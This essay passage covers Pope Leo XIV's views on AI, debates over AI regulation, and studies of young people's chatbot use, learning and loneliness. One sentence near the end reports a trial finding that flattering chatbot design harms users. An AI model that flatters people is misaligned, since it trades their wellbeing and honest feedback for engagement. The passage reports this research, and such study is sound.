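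He also denies in the encyclical that AI is morally neutral, writing that a system built to treat some lives as less worthy is not merely a tool "to be used well". In July he told young people to use AI well. The two remarks are compatible, since most chatbots are not built to rank human lives. But the encyclical holds that some products cannot be put right by good use, a limit on the July advice that the festival crowd did not hear.

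Leo asks governments for robust legal frameworks, independent oversight and sometimes a slower pace in adopting AI. He returned to this on 28 August, when he received members of the International Institute of Administrative Sciences, which studies public administration, after their congress in Rome. In the English text in Catholic Culture's *Pope applauds institute’s attention to AI*, he regrets that AI tools are concentrated in the hands of major companies "which the State struggles to regulate". The Italian phrase could also mean that the state struggles to control the companies themselves. Pace (2026), in *Papa Leone XIV*, quotes him as adding that private interests must not prevail over the good of the human family.

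He was blunter a month later, on 28 September, when he told reporters on a flight from France to Rome that experts' concerns about AI destroying humanity were not "fake news". According to *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, he also criticised technology executives who want no guardrails. He had read that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought there could be a way to build guardrails into certain AI models. Leo was sceptical because, he said, Huang also wanted no limits and "no government regulation". Leo was talking about catastrophe, but his point also applies to teenagers' everyday use of AI, because a company that chooses its own safeguards can drop them when they drive customers away.

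Leo holds that companies and states have duties as well as users, and he tends to tell each audience about its own duties. That is a reasonable way to preach, but a girl who hears only that she should be disciplined, and then fails, may conclude that the fault is all hers. He could have corrected that with one more sentence in the video, repeating what he had told the children in June.

### The case against heavy regulation

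Strict rules have influential opponents. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported when the encyclical came out that technology companies had pushed the White House to oppose regulation. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that fears about AI's danger to humanity were a "hoax", and Huang told CBS News that he agreed with Trump that safety concerns were overblown. If they are right, strict rules would mean giving up the benefits of AI to prevent unlikely harms.

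Trump's other argument is about competition with China. Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026) that he did not mind guardrails so long as they did not leave the United States far behind. His adviser David Sacks objects on more economic grounds. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed rules for the most advanced AI developers in November, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies were using regulation for their own benefit. These companies can afford lawyers and testing that a new rival can't, so rules they help to write may protect them from competition. Leo also complains that too few firms hold too much power over AI.

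According to the Catechism, public authorities should protect society from serious misuse of the media but avoid injuring the freedom of individuals or groups. In the encyclical, Leo asks for institutions capable of "regulating without stifling". That can be hard to do with age limits, because a company can't keep out 12-year-olds without checking everyone's age, and adults may have good reasons not to give a chatbot company their identity documents.

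These arguments are strongest against broad controls on AI development, which Trump and Sacks were mainly discussing. They are much weaker against a narrow rule that products for children must not be designed to make children dependent on them. A small company could comply by leaving out features that encourage dependence, and it is hard to see how such a rule would cause the United States to fall behind China.

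## What studies show about young people and AI

In the Halleluya message, Leo asked young people to use AI in moderation and for good purposes. In the encyclical, he also blamed the people who design it. Researchers have tested parts of all three ideas and have so far found more support for changing what young people use AI for, or how it is designed, than for reducing the hours they spend on it.

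### How many young people use AI

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and published the results in November 2026. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had used it to look up information. Almost 40% of the young Brazilians used AI every day, compared with about 20% of those in the United States, Canada and Britain. Leo's audience in Fortaleza was therefore in a country where young people use AI unusually often.

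Gault writes that more than 16,000 people took part, but the exact figure was 15,925, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1. Gallup collected the answers between 28 May and 21 August, so the survey was still under way when Leo's video came out. In 14 of the countries, Gallup used non-random online samples. People who answer online surveys may well spend more time online than others their age, so the national percentages are rough. The charitable fund of the social media company Pinterest supported the work.

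Many children start using AI long before 15. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit group that campaigns on children's use of media, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used one, including 36% of the nine-year-olds. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) describes a separate survey from March, in which 58% of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used chatbots. The figures may differ because of the wording, since the later survey seems to have asked about children's free time.

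Young people don't seem to enjoy AI very much. Only 11% of the teenagers who used it told the Youth AI Safety Institute that they enjoyed it "a lot". Asked which single platform they could not live without, 4% of all the young people chose ChatGPT, while 32% of the teenagers and 66% of the younger children chose YouTube. Those who had used AI the day before had spent about an hour on it, while a typical teenager spends about eight hours a day on screen entertainment.

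A parent who mainly wants to reduce screen time would therefore do better to limit video before chatbots. The low enjoyment also fits the idea that students use chatbots mostly to save effort.

### Whether AI helps students learn

Leo told American teenagers in 2025 not to ask AI to do their homework, but many young people do. For *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* (2026), the Digital Wellness Lab surveyed nearly 3,000 teenagers and found that the Brazilians used AI most often and viewed it most positively. Nearly half of the Brazilians and about a third of the Americans said they frequently used AI to complete entire assignments.

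Their most common reason was that they didn't know how to do the work. Common Sense Media's March survey had a similar finding: 56% of the children who had trouble concentrating on assignments used AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45% of the rest. Telling these students to be disciplined may stop them from copying, but it won't teach them the maths they are stuck on.

Surveys like these can't show whether AI harms learning. If heavy users get lower marks, it may be because weaker students ask for more help. To find out, researchers need to compare students who differ only in their access to AI, ideally by giving it to some of them at random.

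Few studies of AI in education can test cause and effect. SCALE, a research group at Stanford University, collects papers on the subject and looks for those that can. Its first review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (March 2026), identified 20 such studies among more than 800 papers. In November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues wrote an update that covered only generative AI and included papers published up to the end of June. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) reports that the Stanford researchers found 52 such studies among 1,686 papers, or about 3%.

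Students in these studies generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. In March, SCALE had already found that students often do better while they have an AI tool, but that the gains can shrink or vanish when they work without it. Leo raised much the same question when he asked teenagers whether they would still know how to think if AI disappeared tomorrow. The evidence is still patchy. Only five of the newly added studies of tools for students took place in American schools, and SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) warns against generalising from them to the whole country.

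One experiment shows how an AI tool can help students with practice but harm their learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran it with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023, and published it in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. The students had four 90-minute maths sessions, each of which began with a teacher going over a topic in the usual way.

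The students then practised on a set of problems, with help that the researchers had assigned to each class at random. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had a plain chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. The remaining classes had a tutoring version of the same model. The researchers had given this version the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, and had instructed it to offer hints without revealing the answer. At the end of the session, all the students took an exam on the same material without their books or laptops.

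In the practice sessions, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group with only books, while the tutor group scored about the same as that group. At that rate, a class that would have averaged 60 marks out of 100 with only books would have averaged about 50 with the plain chatbot.

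The conversation records help explain the drop. Students with the plain chatbot often simply asked for the answer, so they practised less than their practice scores suggested. They did not think they had learned less than the others. This is a problem for advice that relies on self-discipline, because students are unlikely to correct a habit they believe is harmless.

Both chatbot groups had the tool for the same sessions, so the difference in their results points to the chatbot's design rather than the time spent using it. The harm largely disappeared when the researchers changed the help a student could get from the tool. But they also gave the tutor the correct solutions, while the plain chatbot was right only about half the time, so the hints may not explain all of the improvement. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4 did, but a student who copies a correct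 answer still hasn't worked it out. Leo's rule about homework looks sound on this evidence.

Students who used the tutor learned no more than those with textbooks, but other designs have done better. SCALE's *Research Notes* describes two randomised trials in which AI built into live maths tutoring by chat improved students' results. In one, Google and the education company Eedi Labs tested LearnLM, with a human tutor reviewing its replies to students. This supervised system differs from the chatbots teenagers use alone, and it costs more to run.

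### Why lonely people might use AI more

Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than those who did not. Common Sense Media found a similar pattern with AI use of every kind, including homework help. In its March survey, 54% of children who used AI every day felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never.

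The same pattern would appear whether AI makes young people lonely or lonely young people are more likely to turn to AI. In an invented example, 300 out of 1,000 teenagers are lonely, half of the lonely ones and 26% of the others use an AI companion, and the companion has no effect on anybody's loneliness. Of the 332 users, 150 (45%) would be lonely, compared with 150 (22%) of the 668 non-users. Loneliness would be about twice as common among users even though the companions had caused none of it.

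Users of AI companions could still be lonelier than non-users even if the companions helped. If companions ended loneliness for one in ten of their lonely users, 41% of users would still be lonely, a far higher share than among non-users. Gallup's researchers warn that their findings can't determine whether AI use affects loneliness, loneliness affects AI use, or something else in young people's lives explains both.

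Both effects may occur at once. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR in *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that early data suggest a cycle in which children with worse mental health seek out AI, and using it may then make their problems worse. Researchers who followed more than 2,000 people in English-speaking countries for a year found a similar cycle, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and people who increased their use tended to feel worse afterwards. The researchers accounted for events such as a breakup or a house move, which could have led people both to use chatbots more and to feel worse. This is better evidence than a single survey, but a slower decline, such as a friendship fading over several months, could still have skewed the results.

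A randomised trial could settle the matter, but the largest early one did not randomise how much people used the chatbot, which is what Leo's word "moderate" refers to. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject.

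At the end of the trial, the people who had spent the most time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. However, participants chose how long to continue past five minutes, and lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer, which is the same problem the surveys have. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

The randomised comparisons gave mixed results. People assigned to personal conversations became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to depend on the chatbot less. The voices seemed to help at first, but the advantage faded among heavy users. So the kind of use probably makes some difference, but not in a way that would give teenagers a simple rule to follow.

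Other trials found that AI companions can relieve loneliness in the short term. Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion, and that the benefit was about as large as after talking to another person. This is consistent with the year-long study, since a companion could ease loneliness for an evening and still leave a person lonelier by the end of the year. The clearest randomised evidence of a downside comes from the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues and concerns flattery, which depends on how the AI is designed.

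Most young people have not replaced their friends with AI. Across the countries in Gallup's survey, a median of 93% had a close friend whom they saw in person. But a quarter of the American children who had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI told Common Sense Media that they sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do. This is close to Leo's warning about an unreal world. Even if AI doesn't understand these children as well as they feel it does, some of them may be right that the people around them don't understand them very well.

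Home life also seems to matter much more than anything young people do online. Gallup's respondents who felt safe at home, had comfortable family finances and got on well with their caregiver rated their lives 3.4 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than those in the opposite situation. Scrolling through short videos was the only online activity associated with lower ratings after the researchers allowed for other factors. These are correlations too, but they are a reason not to expect much from limiting chatbots alone.

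### Whether self-set limits work

Gallup's researchers measured "digital attachment", a score that combines time on a favourite platform, use in bed at night and feeling lost without a phone. Of those with very high scores, 42% reported marked loneliness, compared with 20% of those with low scores, as the Russian online newspaper Век reports in *Исследование* (2026) ("Study"). Loneliness could keep people on their phones at night, so this doesn't prove that the evening limit Leo suggested in June would help, or show whether anyone would keep to it.

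The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested self-set limits on phone use in "Digital Addiction", published in the American Economic Review in 2022. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, starting the next day. Nobody told or paid them to set limits. Over 12 weeks, people with the tool spent 22 minutes less per day, or 16% less, on social media, web browsers and YouTube than people without it.

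The researchers also offered a separate group money to use the same apps less for three weeks. That group cut its use by 56 minutes a day during those weeks, by 19 minutes in the three weeks after the payments ended, and by 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. This supports the Catechism's view that practice makes restraint easier, though the effect was fading. The researchers estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31% of social media use.

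These results are encouraging for Leo's advice, but they don't show that willpower alone is enough, because people with the tool chose a limit in advance and had software to hold them to it. They were also adults who had volunteered for a study of phone use, in the unusual spring of 2020. Limiting use is harder for a 14-year-old whose friends are all still online at ten o'clock.

There is much less evidence about limiting AI. Common Sense Media found that 20% of the children who used AI, and 42% of those who used it daily, thought a month without it would be hard. Some of them may be dependent on it, but people also miss useful things that they use sensibly, and most office workers would find a month without email hard. Homework is more worrying, because 28% of the children who used AI for it every day said they had difficulty starting or finishing it when they couldn't use AI.

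As with the history essay, a student would need a limit on what the chatbot does, because a time limit wouldn't solve this problem. In 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that guides students with questions and hints, somewhat like the tutor in the Turkish experiment. Students can turn it off at any time, so a useful trial would measure how many still use it the night before an essay is due, and whether more would if they could lock it on in advance.
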